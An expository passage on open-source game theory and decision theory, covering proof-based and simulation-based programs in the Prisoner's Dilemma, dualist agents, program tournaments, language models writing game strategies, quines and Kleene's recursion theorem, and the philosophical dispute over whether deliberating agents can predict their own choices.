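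When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what two DUPOCs would do, around 95% guessed that the proof search would run out and both would defect. The usual reason is that a proof of cooperation would have to contain a proof about the other program's proof, and so on without end. By the same reasoning, two CUPODs would find no proof of defection and would cooperate.

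For large $k$ both predictions are wrong. Two DUPOCs cooperate, as shown above, and two CUPODs defect. If there is a short enough proof that CUPOD defects against its copy, CUPOD finds it and defects. The statement "CUPOD defects against its copy" therefore has the form that Löb's theorem requires, and PA proves it. An endless chain seemed necessary, but the self-referential sentence makes a finite proof possible. The two rules differ only in their default actions and what they look for, and each pair ends up doing the opposite of its default.

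The result extends to programs that cooperate only with some probability. In this version, each program cooperates with probability $q$ if it can prove that the other cooperates with at least that probability. If $q$ is at least one half, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least $2q - 1$, which is 0.8 when $q$ is 0.9.

Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first consider moving from rules like CUPOD's to rules like DUPOC's. This advice goes well beyond the mathematics, since few institutions search for formal proofs. The outcome when DUPOC plays CUPOD is still an open mathematical problem, although Critch and colleagues conjecture that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

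### Taking advantage of unconditional cooperators

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always returns C, and gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this loss. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1, a stronger system, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always returns D. CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3.

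PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The second test needs this axiom because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system would prove every statement, including that one, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. With the extra axiom, we can reason that PA proves DefectBot defects, so it cannot also prove that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot must defect.

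PrudentBot defects against DefectBot for the same reason, and PA+1 can prove this as well. FairBot and PrudentBot therefore both pass the second test. The argument from Löb's theorem applies to the first test as before, so PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies. It is also unexploitable. If PrudentBot used only PA for both tests, it would no longer cooperate with itself.

### Running the opponent instead of proving things about it

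Proofs are hard to find when the opponent is, say, a large neural network. A program could instead run the opponent and copy its action, but two programs that both do this would call each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved the problem with a small amount of chance. His ε-grounded FairBot usually copies, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it cooperates without looking:

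```
def GroundedFairBot(source):
    with probability epsilon:
        return C
    return run(source, my_source)
```

Here `run(source, my_source)` runs the opponent and gives it the ε-grounded FairBot's own text as input. Suppose two of these programs play each other and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The first has a 90% chance of running the second, which has a 90% chance of running the first again, and so on. The chance that the chain exceeds $n$ runs is $0.9^n$, or about half a percent for 50 runs, and its average length is $1/\varepsilon = 10$. The chain therefore ends with probability 1. The last program in it returns C without running its opponent, every program before it copies that C, and both players cooperate. The chain also ends if only one of the two has a positive $\varepsilon$.

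A large $\varepsilon$ shortens the calculation but gives opponents a reason to defect. Suppose that the opponent cooperates with probability $p$. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)p$. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, cooperating costs a player 1, and the other side's cooperation brings in 2, on top of the 1 that each earns when both defect. The opponent's expected payoff is therefore

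$$1 - p + 2\,[\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)p] = 1 + 2\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, this increases with $p$, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns 2. If $\varepsilon$ is above one half, the opponent does best by always defecting. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium as long as $\varepsilon \le 1/2$. The limit depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses 3 for mutual cooperation, 4 for defecting against a cooperator and 1 for mutual defection, which raises the limit to $2/3$.

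Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Each level of simulation corresponds to an earlier round. The program cooperates with DefectBot with probability $\varepsilon$, so it can lose a little to it. It also cooperates with CooperateBot, as FairBot does. But it responds only to what the opponent does when run, so it treats two programs the same way if they behave identically, even if their source code differs. In the terms of the previous section, the opponent's policy is the only feature of the opponent that affects the program's action.

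Programs that cooperate with copies of themselves might still fail to cooperate with each other. Oesterheld showed in 2022 that FairBot, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot all cooperate with one another, given one adjustment. The simplest case is FairBot against the ε-grounded FairBot. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates if FairBot does, so Löb's theorem applies again.

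PrudentBot needs the adjustment because its second test requires proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, and the ε-grounded FairBot doesn't always defect. The adjusted test must accept proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least $\theta$, where $\theta$ is no greater than $1 - \varepsilon$.

CliqueBot cooperates with none of these programs. They are more robust than CliqueBot, but Oesterheld told Filan that nobody has turned robustness into a formal solution concept. He added that a game theorist who saw his later work found this strange. It is not obvious how much deviation a program should tolerate in its opponent. An extra space in the opponent's code should make no difference, but it is less clear how to treat an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time.

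### Simulation with three or more players

Tennenholtz's theorem covers games with any number of players, but the ε-grounded FairBot works only for two. With three players, a program that simulated both of the others would start $2 - 2\varepsilon$ further simulations on average. This is nearly two for a small $\varepsilon$, so new simulations would start faster than old ones finish.

Simulating one opponent chosen at random does not always help. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a three-player game in which the first player can punish either of the other two. If the first player simulates the second and sees a defection, it can't tell whether the second defected first or is punishing the third, so it doesn't know which of them to punish.

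Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving every program a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input. The program counts how many numbers come before the first one below $\varepsilon$. If this count, $T$, is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, at every earlier stage by passing them the sequence with some of its first numbers removed. The simulated programs then find a smaller count, so the nesting never goes deeper than $T$. These simulations give the program a full history of what everyone did, as in a repeated game, and it acts on that history.

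The programs halt with probability 1, but they repeat the same simulations so many times that their expected running time is infinite for small $\varepsilon$. Storing the result of each simulation makes the expected time finite.

The payoffs these programs can sustain depend on whether they all receive the same random sequence. Cooper and colleagues prove that if they do, they can sustain any achievable payoffs that give every player strictly more than the threat point, including payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices. This folk theorem is almost as strong as Tennenholtz's.

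Some equilibria cannot be reached without a shared sequence. An example is a game between three pirates with 30 gold pieces, in which each pirate can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, and when several defect, the first two in numerical order get 14 each. If two pirates hire lawyers, all three get 9 whatever the third does, but one lawyer cannot stop a defector. Two pirates can therefore hold the third to 9 if they act together.

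Now suppose that each program has its own random sequence, and that the first pirate submits a program that defects with probability $3/4$. It decides using a number so far along the sequence that the simulations never remove it. When the second pirate's program simulates the first, the simulated program either defects at every stage or cooperates at every stage, depending on the second program's sequence. The third pirate's program also simulates the first, using its own independent sequence. Each simulation shows defection with probability $3/4$, so both do with probability $9/16$.

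If they hire lawyers whenever they see a defection, the first pirate gets 9 in those cases. In the other 7 cases out of 16, the first pirate gets 14 with probability $3/4$ and 10 with probability $1/4$, or 13 on average:

$$\tfrac{9}{16} \times 9 + \tfrac{7}{16} \times 13 = 10.75$$

If they defect in response instead of hiring lawyers, the first pirate still gets about 10.66. Both figures exceed 10, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium for these programs. With a shared sequence, the pirates would see the same simulated history and could punish the defector together.

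The difficulty disappears in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate terms, one for each player's action. The effects of punishments then add up, so it no longer matters whether the punishments happen together. Cooper and colleagues recover a folk theorem for these games that doesn't require shared randomness. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is one of these games, since a player's own cooperation always lowers their payoff by 1 and the opponent's cooperation always raises it by 2.

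Other ways of simulating opponents can reach some further equilibria, but Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, simulation-based programs cannot reach all the equilibria covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. Exactly how much they can reach is an open question. Programs that compare texts can sustain full cooperation among the pirates, because if one pirate submits a different program, the other two both read the changed text. They detect the change with certainty and at the same time, whatever the new program would do.

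## What a program earns when it ignores that it is read

A dualist agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma treats its opponent's move as a fact about the environment. It may be unsure of that fact, so let $q$ be the probability it gives to the opponent cooperating. Only its own move is in its output channel, so it uses the same $q$ to evaluate both options:

$$\text{cooperate: } 2q$$

$$\text{defect: } 3q + (1-q) = 1 + 2q$$

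Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating for every value of $q$, so no information about the opponent can change the dualist's choice. Suppose the dualist faces FairBot and correctly predicts that FairBot will defect. It sets $q$ to 0, defects, and earns 1, as it expected. Nothing it observes would reveal that a program returning C would have earned 2.

Anyone who reads the dualist's code can see that it returns D against every opponent. FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate only when they can prove that the other program cooperates, and no such proof exists here. However elaborate the dualist's calculation is, both therefore defect against it, just as they do against DefectBot.

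Patrick LaVictoire, one of Barasz's co-authors, argued about this with a reader on LessWrong. The reader proposed putting whole programs, instead of moves, in the rows and columns of the payoff table and looking for a Nash equilibrium. LaVictoire at first agreed that a clever agent using CDT could reach cooperation this way, but then withdrew the claim. He wrote that if the agent treats its output as separate from the rest of the causal graph, it will still prefer to output a program that always defects.

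The reader asked how that separation could make sense once the opponent has the agent's source code. LaVictoire replied that CDT prescribes it. The agent counts its influence on anyone who sees its action, but not on anyone who predicts that action.

The reader answered that the decision in this game is what source code to write, and that changing the code can change what both programs do. This is true for a programmer who has not yet handed the code over, and ordinary causal reasoning covers that case. But the dualist considered here is a program that is already running, and its opponent already has its code.

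### A field of five programs

The dualist's loss depends on its opponent. In the table below, each program plays one opponent of every type, including a copy of itself. Each cell gives the payoff of the program on the left.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Dualist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
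| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Dualist | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

The dualist and PrudentBot each earn 3 against CooperateBot, but the dualist earns one unit less than PrudentBot against each of the two programs that search for proofs.

Other mixtures give other rankings. In a large population, let $c$, $f$ and $r$ be the shares of CooperateBots, FairBots and PrudentBots, and let the rest be DefectBots and dualists. The average payoffs are then

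$$\text{dualist: } 1 + 2c$$

$$\text{FairBot: } 1 + c + f + r$$

$$\text{PrudentBot: } 1 + 2c + f + r$$

The dualist averages $f + r$ fewer points per opponent than PrudentBot, where $f + r$ is the share of opponents that cooperate only if they can prove the other program will cooperate. With no such opponents, the two score the same. The dualist beats FairBot whenever $c$, the share of CooperateBots, exceeds $f + r$. Against six CooperateBots, two DefectBots, one FairBot and one PrudentBot, the dualist totals 22, FairBot 18 and PrudentBot 24. Against one CooperateBot, one DefectBot, four FairBots and four PrudentBots, the totals are 12, 19 and 20.

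PrudentBot never does worse than the dualist in these populations, but only because they contain no program that rewards defectors or reacts to irrelevant features of its opponent's source code. `LineCounter`, for example, would cooperate with a short enough dualist and defect against a longer PrudentBot.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof-checking software Lean to work out how a larger field of eight programs play against one another. With the payoffs used here, DefectBot comes fourth with 12 points. DUPOC, the FairBot with a limited proof search, comes first with 17, and CooperateBot gets 10. DefectBot's best results are 3s against CooperateBot and DBot, a program that cooperates with DefectBot and defects against CooperateBot. Two of DUPOC's results depend on an unsolved question about the length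 of certain proofs, and its total assumes that those proofs exceed its search limit.

DUPOC also gets 3 against CUPOD, the program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. Critch and colleagues had conjectured this outcome, and Duclaux and colleagues prove it for their own proof system. Swapping C and D everywhere turns DUPOC into CUPOD and every proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions against each other. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

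To see which programs would survive, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which a program's share grows when it earns more than the average. Every population drawn at random from the eight programs ended in full cooperation. DUPOC coexisted with CooperateBot and a program called TitForTatBot in most of these populations and was the only survivor in some. Slightly fewer populations reached full cooperation in two variants, 97.5% with ten programs and 95.9% under the opposite assumption about proof lengths. But a population made up entirely of defectors would stay that way.

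### When the opponent may not have read the code

So far every opponent has had full access to the code. Suppose instead that the opponent reads the program with probability $p$ and then makes the same move as the program. Otherwise it moves independently and cooperates with probability $q$. The expected payoffs are

$$\text{cooperate: } 2p + 2q\,(1-p)$$

$$\text{defect: } p + (1 + 2q)(1-p)$$

The payoff from cooperating minus the payoff from defecting is $2p - 1$, whatever $q$ is, so cooperating earns more only if $p$ exceeds $1/2$. When $q$ is 0.5 and $p$ is 0.8, cooperating earns 1.8 and defecting earns 1.2. If $p$ drops to 0.3, cooperating earns 1.3 and defecting earns 1.7. The dualist leaves $p$ out of its calculation and always defects. That is the better move when $p$ is below $1/2$, but it earns $2p - 1$ less than cooperating when $p$ is above $1/2$.

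The ε-grounded FairBot copies its opponent with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so the earlier limit of $\varepsilon \le 1/2$ is the same condition. With other payoffs, the threshold can depend on $q$. If mutual cooperation earns 3, mutual defection 1, defecting against a cooperator 5 and cooperating with a defector 0, the threshold lies between $1/3$ and $1/2$.

*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) studies a similar idea without source code. It calls players translucent if they may believe that changing their own strategy would lead others to change theirs. Standard game theory treats players as opaque, so one player's change of strategy does not affect the strategies of the others. Translucent players can reach considerably more efficient outcomes than opaque ones.

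*Translucent Players* (2016) applies the idea to social dilemmas, where a player believes that the other would detect a switch with probability $\alpha$ and respond to it. If both players intend to cooperate, one who switches to defection gets 3 if the other doesn't notice and 1 if the other notices and defects too, for an average of $3 - 2\alpha$. Cooperating earns 2, which is at least as good as switching when $\alpha \ge 1/2$.

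If the player is only 80% sure that the other intends to cooperate, $\alpha$ must be at least 0.625. This condition is stricter than the one for $p$ because detection can only remove cooperation that was already there, whereas an opponent that matches the program's move also rewards it for cooperating.

These calculations do not settle whether an agent is justified in believing that its opponent would respond. If a player's face reveals a decision before the other player moves, the decision causes the response, and CDT takes that response into account. If the opponent read the program before the agent decided, CDT holds the opponent's response fixed even when $p$ is 1. An agent using CDT can therefore be translucent in the first case and behave like the dualist in the second.

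Duclaux and colleagues identify a condition under which a program game has the same outcomes as the base game, even though the programs get some information about each other. In their model, each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be, instead of the opponent's text. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program and any action, the player can substitute a program that takes that action and looks the same to the opponent. If both players have them, the pure program equilibria lead to the same actions as the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players then defect, as the dualist's reasoning predicts.

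Full access to the code rules out such substitutions, because no two programs look the same. But a program that only tests its opponent's behavior on certain inputs cannot detect a program that cooperates on those inputs and defects on all others. Tests therefore deter defection only if the program being tested cannot distinguish the real game from a test. Duclaux and colleagues varied how much information their eight programs had about one another. More information generally increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that evolving populations reached, except in narrow ranges where the programs had little information.

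### Games in which being readable hurts

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. An opponent who can read the program's code can always ignore it, so access to the code cannot lower the best result the opponent can guarantee. Being readable therefore cannot raise the best result the program can guarantee.

Matching pennies shows how large the loss can be. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. If the first player's program always returns heads, an opponent that reads it returns tails and wins every time. A program that tosses a fair coin while it runs averages 0, because an opponent cannot predict the toss from the code. If the coin instead lands heads with probability $b$, an opponent that reads the program can limit its average to $-|2b-1|$.

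A dualist has no reason to toss the coin. It treats the opponent's choice as fixed, so it expects a toss to earn the average of what heads and tails would earn, which is never more than the better of the two. If it thinks the opponent is equally likely to choose either side, it is indifferent and may return whichever option its code lists first. It then expects to earn 0 but loses 1. Here, too, the dualist loses because it ignores that its opponent reads its code, but the remedy is to become unpredictable rather than visibly cooperative.

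Being readable can also hurt a program when the players' interests partly agree, as it does when CooperateBot meets PrudentBot. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Suppose each earns 2 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver earns 1 and the other earns 3. Now suppose one player submits a program that reads the opponent's code and makes the best reply to it. If the other player can read this program in advance, they can submit "always drive straight", and the first player's program will swerve and earn 1.

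A dualist sometimes benefits from its inflexibility in this game. If it thinks the opponent is more likely than not to swerve, it drives straight. An opponent that reads its code and makes the best reply then swerves, and the dualist earns 3. But if the dualist expects the opponent to drive straight, it swerves, this opponent drives straight, and the dualist earns 1.

### Tournaments between submitted programs

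LessWrong members tested these ideas in 2013 with a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma tournament. Each entrant submitted a Scheme function that received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C or D. A program that returned anything else, or nothing, scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if the program had defected. Each of the 21 entries played every other entry once.

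The three highest scorers ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. Because single rounds between random programs leave a lot to luck, a participant later reran the whole tournament 100 times:

| Entrant | Behaviour | Tournament score | Average over 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Random, usually defects | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Random | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Random | 36 | 32.48 |
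| selbram | Defected in every tournament match | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | Defected against all but three CooperateBots | 33 | 37.08 |
| Three CooperateBots | Always cooperate | 24, 28 and 26 | 26.1 each |

The three CooperateBots behaved identically but finished up to four points apart in the original run. In the reruns, the random programs dropped to third, sixth and seventh, and the two programs that defected against nearly everyone took the top places.

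The program by selbram was meant to imitate its opponent after checking that the opponent could reproduce its own code, but it never cooperated. Another participant found that all but two of the programs that had cooperated with it would also have cooperated with a plain DefectBot. A dualist would therefore probably have finished near the top.

This fits the formulas above, in which the dualist does well when many opponents cooperate regardless and few read competently. One entrant noticed before the deadline that their program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, and submitted it anyway. Reading was also risky. Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent that ran it twice would exceed the time limit and score nothing. The rule against playing copies also helped defectors, because a program that cooperates with itself could not benefit from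 doing so.

In 2014 tetronian2 organised a second tournament, in Haskell, in which programs could run each other but not view each other's source code. Eleven programs played repeated games of 100 rounds, with the weaker ones eliminated after each stage, and tetronian2 ran the whole contest 1,000 times. This time DefectBot never survived the first stage. The joint winners, CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot, simulated each opponent to find out whether it would punish defection, and cooperated if it would.

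The 2014 result is weaker evidence about reading than it first appears, because with 100 rounds to play, an opponent can punish a defector without having examined its program. SimHatingTitForTat, which ran no simulations, had the second-highest average score. Being predictable also hurt one program in the tournament. DavidMonRoBot's author designed it to be easy to predict, and in 32 of the 1,000 contests it reached the final against TatForTit, which simulated its opponents' future moves. TatForTit cooperated until the second-to-last round, when it defected while DavidMonRoBot was still cooperating, and won.

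### Programs and strategies written for language models

Language models can now write and read such programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models read them by asking whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, the most accurate, was right for 87.6% of the programs, and for 84.2% after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models that answered without reasoning first did much worse. Mistral Small scored 40.2% that way and 79.7% when it reasoned step by step. Programs that used chance were harder to classify.

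In this test the opponent never varied. A program that reads its opponent and adapts is harder to predict. To study this harder task, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had two copies of the model Kimi-K2 write Python programs to play each other. Each pairing lasted ten stages. In every stage the two programs played ten rounds, and each received the other's source code while running. Before writing its next program, each copy of Kimi-K2 also received its opponent's code from the previous stage. The researchers repeated every pairing ten times.

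The two games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. In the Coin Game, a player earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one of that colour. Some copies had instructions simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped.

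All three types earned the most against the cooperative type. The deceptive type, despite its instructions, did not substantially outperform its opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also found that programs used the opponent's code while running most in the first stage, and that this use then fell sharply. The models were still responding to each other, since a second model acting as judge classified only 9.9% of later strategies as independent of the opponent's previous program. They read the opponent's code between games, when writing the next program, and the programs relied increasingly on the history of moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler as the models settled on variants of tit for tat.

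When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner let the more successful types spread, a population of cooperative types was stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over. These results don't directly measure the dualist's loss, because no type was an unconditional defector, and in a repeated game tit for tat can punish defection without reading any code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an experiment by A. Hutter, *Learning in Two-Player Games Between Transparent Opponents* (2020), in which transparent agents trained by reinforcement did not converge on cooperation. So transparency alone may not be enough for learners to find the cooperative programs.

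Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, did include an unconditional taker, a strategy that keeps everything regardless of the recipient. In this game, a "dictator" either splits a sum equally with a recipient or keeps all of it, and the recipient has no say. Each strategy is a short text in plain English that may refer to what the recipient's text reveals. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 reads both texts and decides whether the dictator's strategy implies splitting or keeping the sum. Every strategy plays both roles against every other strategy and against itself.

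A dictator who ignores that others will read its text should always take. Glass measures utility as $\ln(1+v)$ for a sum of $v$, so with 60 to divide, taking everything gives the dictator 4.11, which is 0.68 more than the 3.43 each side gets from sharing. But a strategy that takes may lose the 3.43 it would have received when it was the recipient, so receiving one share makes up for giving about five.

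Selfish, which never shares, came last of nine strategies. Only Generous, which always shares, shared with it. Mirror, which shares with exactly those strategies that would share with it, came first. Eight of the nine shared with Mirror, including its own copy. Compared with Mirror, Selfish saved about 5.4 by never sharing but lost about 24 because seven fewer strategies shared with it.

A language model can recognise a cooperative strategy however it is worded, which CliqueBot cannot do for a program, but the model can also misread a strategy. Here too, the ranking depends on which strategies compete. Seven of Glass's nine strategies were conditional, and all seven took from Selfish. If Selfish had faced only copies of Generous, it would have received a share from each, given nothing back and finished first.

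## What a coherent self-model requires

The coherence of an agent's self-model depends on whether its beliefs about its program, its actions and its hardware are consistent with each other. A low payoff doesn't show that they are inconsistent. For example, a dualist that plays against FairBot earns less than it could have, even if it correctly predicts FairBot's move.

To have a coherent self-model, an agent needs access to a description of its own program, and its predictions of its own actions must not contradict that description. It must also know which physical system is running the program. Finally, it needs a consistent account of what else it could do, so that it can compare its options without contradicting something it knows. An agent can meet only some of these requirements. A chess program that stores its own source code has a description of itself but no information about which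 computer it is running on. A dog that protects an injured paw knows which body is its own but has no description of how its brain works.

### Access to its own program

It may seem impossible for a program to contain its own full text, because the text would have to include a copy of itself, which would include another copy, and so on. This short Python program shows that the nesting is unnecessary:

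```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap marked `%r`. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result, which is exactly the two lines above. The program uses the template both as the text with the gap and as the text that fills it. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

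A program can also use its text for something other than printing:

```
s = 's = %r\nmy_source = s %% s\nprint(len(my_source))'
my_source = s % s
print(len(my_source))
```

This program prints 95, the number of characters in its own three lines, including the two line breaks. CliqueBot can obtain `my_source` in the same way.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result in 1938. Let $t(s, x)$ be any computable procedure that takes a text $s$ and an input $x$. Kleene's recursion theorem states that there is a program $e$ such that

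$$e(x) = t(e, x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

For any computation on a program's source code, some program performs it on its own source code. To prove this, let $t(p, x)$ be any computable function of a program's text $p$ and an input $x$, and let $S(a, b)$ be the text of program $a$ with its first input fixed as $b$. Some program $m$ takes two inputs, $a$ and $x$, and returns $t(S(a, a), x)$. Now let $e = S(m, m)$. Running $e$ on $x$ means running $m$ on $m$ and $x$, which returns $t(S(m, m), x)$, and this is $t(e, x)$.

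Self-description is therefore logically possible, and a dualist program such as AIXI*tl* can have its own code. AIXI itself cannot, because no program computes it. But the theorem does not guarantee that an agent's theory makes any use of the code. A dualist might store its code as it would any other text.

The text can also be out of date. If someone changes the last line of the program above to `print(0)`, the variable `my_source` will still contain the old last line. A quine reconstructs the program its author wrote and does not check what the machine is running. To check, the agent needs evidence from outside, such as a robot gets when it learns its code by examining itself.

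### Predictions that do not contradict the program

An agent that has its own code could try to predict its action by running the code. If the code begins by making the same prediction, the process never ends. A commenter on Paul Christiano's LessWrong post *AIXI and Existential Despair* describes this problem for computable approximations of AIXI. To work out what follows if it outputs 0, the agent runs a model of the world. The model contains the agent, which is also working out what follows if it outputs 0, and so on. Another comment points out that people cannot simulate themselves either, yet can still believe that human behaviour results from physical law and make predictions on that basis.

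Some self-predictions fail even with unlimited computing power. Suppose that `predict` takes a program and a history and always returns either C or D. The following program consults it and does the opposite:

```
def Contrary(history):
    if predict(my_source, history) == C:
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

`Contrary` returns D if `predict` returns C, and C if `predict` returns D, so the prediction is wrong in both cases. Kleene's theorem ensures that such a program exists for every procedure of this kind, so no procedure can correctly predict every program. This is a diagonal argument, like Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

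An outside observer can still predict `Contrary` by running `predict` and reversing the answer. `predict` fails only because `Contrary` receives its answer and does the opposite. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the similar claim that even someone with full information about a free agent and its situation cannot always predict its choice, although the agent never chooses at random.

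A dualist agent avoids this difficulty by not predicting its present choice. AIXI works out what would follow from each action and takes the best one, without estimating how likely it is to take each. But it assumes that it will choose the best action in every later cycle, which follows from its definition only as long as nothing alters the machine. Ring and Orseau dropped this assumption because it is false if something does.

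### The dispute over predicting one's own choice

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent that is still deliberating should assign any probability to its present options. Isaac Levi coined the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction", and Wolfgang Spohn holds a similar view. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of this view. The weak thesis rules out giving any of one's present options a probability of 0 or 1, while the strong thesis rules out giving them any probability.

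The strong thesis seems to be a problem for EDT, which uses the probability of each outcome given an action. The usual definition of this conditional probability divides by the probability of the action. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent could have the conditional probabilities without having a probability for the action. But he shows that if the agent has enough conditional probabilities, they determine the action's probability.

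Newcomb's problem can illustrate this. Suppose the agent thinks the opaque box is full with probability 0.99 if it takes one box and 0.01 if it takes both. Suppose it also thinks that it will take one box with probability 0.99 if the opaque box is full and 0.01 if it is empty. Let $a$ be the probability that it takes one box and $b$ the probability that the opaque box is full. Then

$$a = 0.01 + 0.98\,b \quad \text{and} \quad b = 0.01 + 0.98\,a$$

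The only solution is $a = b = 0.5$. EDT needs only the probabilities of the box's contents given the agent's choice, so an agent that follows the strong thesis can use EDT if it has no opinion about its choice given the contents.

Spohn's argument for the strong thesis relies on the view that a person's probability for an event is the rate at which they would bet on it. Someone who thinks 90 is a fair price for a bet that pays 200 gives the event a probability of 0.45. Suppose an agent can do A or B and prefers B by 4 units. If someone offers it a bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15, it should take the bet and do A, because the gain of 5 exceeds the 4 it loses by giving up B. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, the gain is only 2, so the agent should decline. The price is two thirds of the prize in both bets, so no single betting rate can explain both decisions.

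Rabinowicz replies that offering the agent a bet on A gives it a new motive to do A, which changes the probability the bet was supposed to measure. He concludes that bets measure such probabilities poorly, not that the probabilities don't exist. He also describes a way to avoid the problem in principle. The agent agrees to buy or sell a bet on A at a stated price, with no idea which it will have to do, so the agreement gives it no extra reason for or against A. If it judges options by their worst expected result, it will accept exactly when the price divided by the prize equals its probability for A.

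In Levi's own argument, an agent prefers *a* to *b* and can combine either with a bet that it will choose *a*. If it takes the bet and chooses *a*, it cannot lose money as long as the price of the bet is no higher than the prize. It should therefore be willing to pay as much as the prize for the bet, which on the betting view means that it is certain it will choose *a*. But then *b* is no longer an option for it, so the principles of rational choice have nothing left to rule out.

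Rabinowicz objects that an agent may be willing to do two things together, and one of them alone, but not the other alone. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes, and even more willing to change lanes and accelerate, but will not want to accelerate if there is any doubt about changing lanes. Similarly, an agent may be willing to choose *a*, with or without the bet, but unwilling to take the bet if it has any doubt about choosing *a*. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that this agent controls both the bet and the act, so it has no room for doubt. He adds that he never considered probabilities for an agent's own acts incoherent in themselves. An agent may have them, but they are a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation because it must not use them to calculate expected values.

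Spohn, too, argues that an agent has no use for probabilities of its own choices, since it chooses the act it likes best, however probable that act is. Rabinowicz finds several uses for them. An agent can save effort by giving little thought to options it is very unlikely to choose. These probabilities can also explain why some decisions are unstable. In the Death in Damascus problem, a man believes that Death has predicted whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting for him there. As he inclines towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so Damascus looks better. When he inclines towards Damascus, the reverse happens. This process is hard to describe without giving him changing probabilities for his own choice.

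Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, goes further and argues that such beliefs are essential to agency. An agent becomes more confident that it will decide on A as A looks better, and deliberation normally ends when the agent is certain. Most beliefs formed this way would be wishful thinking, but beliefs about one's own decisions can make themselves true. Joyce agrees with Levi that "I am likely to do A" is never a reason to do A, so he excludes the probabilities of acts from every expected utility calculation.

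Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the strong thesis because it would leave gaps in a rational agent's probabilities whenever the agent deliberated. He argues that these gaps would undermine the standard definition of conditional probability and much else in decision theory.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think much of the dispute is about terminology. They imagine a person who carries a digital assistant that uses past purchases and restaurant bookings to estimate what its owner will do. The agent has probabilities for its present choices if the assistant counts as part of the agent, but may have none otherwise. On their reading, Joyce and Levi agree on the main point, that a deliberating agent may disregard its evidence about what it is likely to do. Joyce calls this the evidential autonomy thesis.

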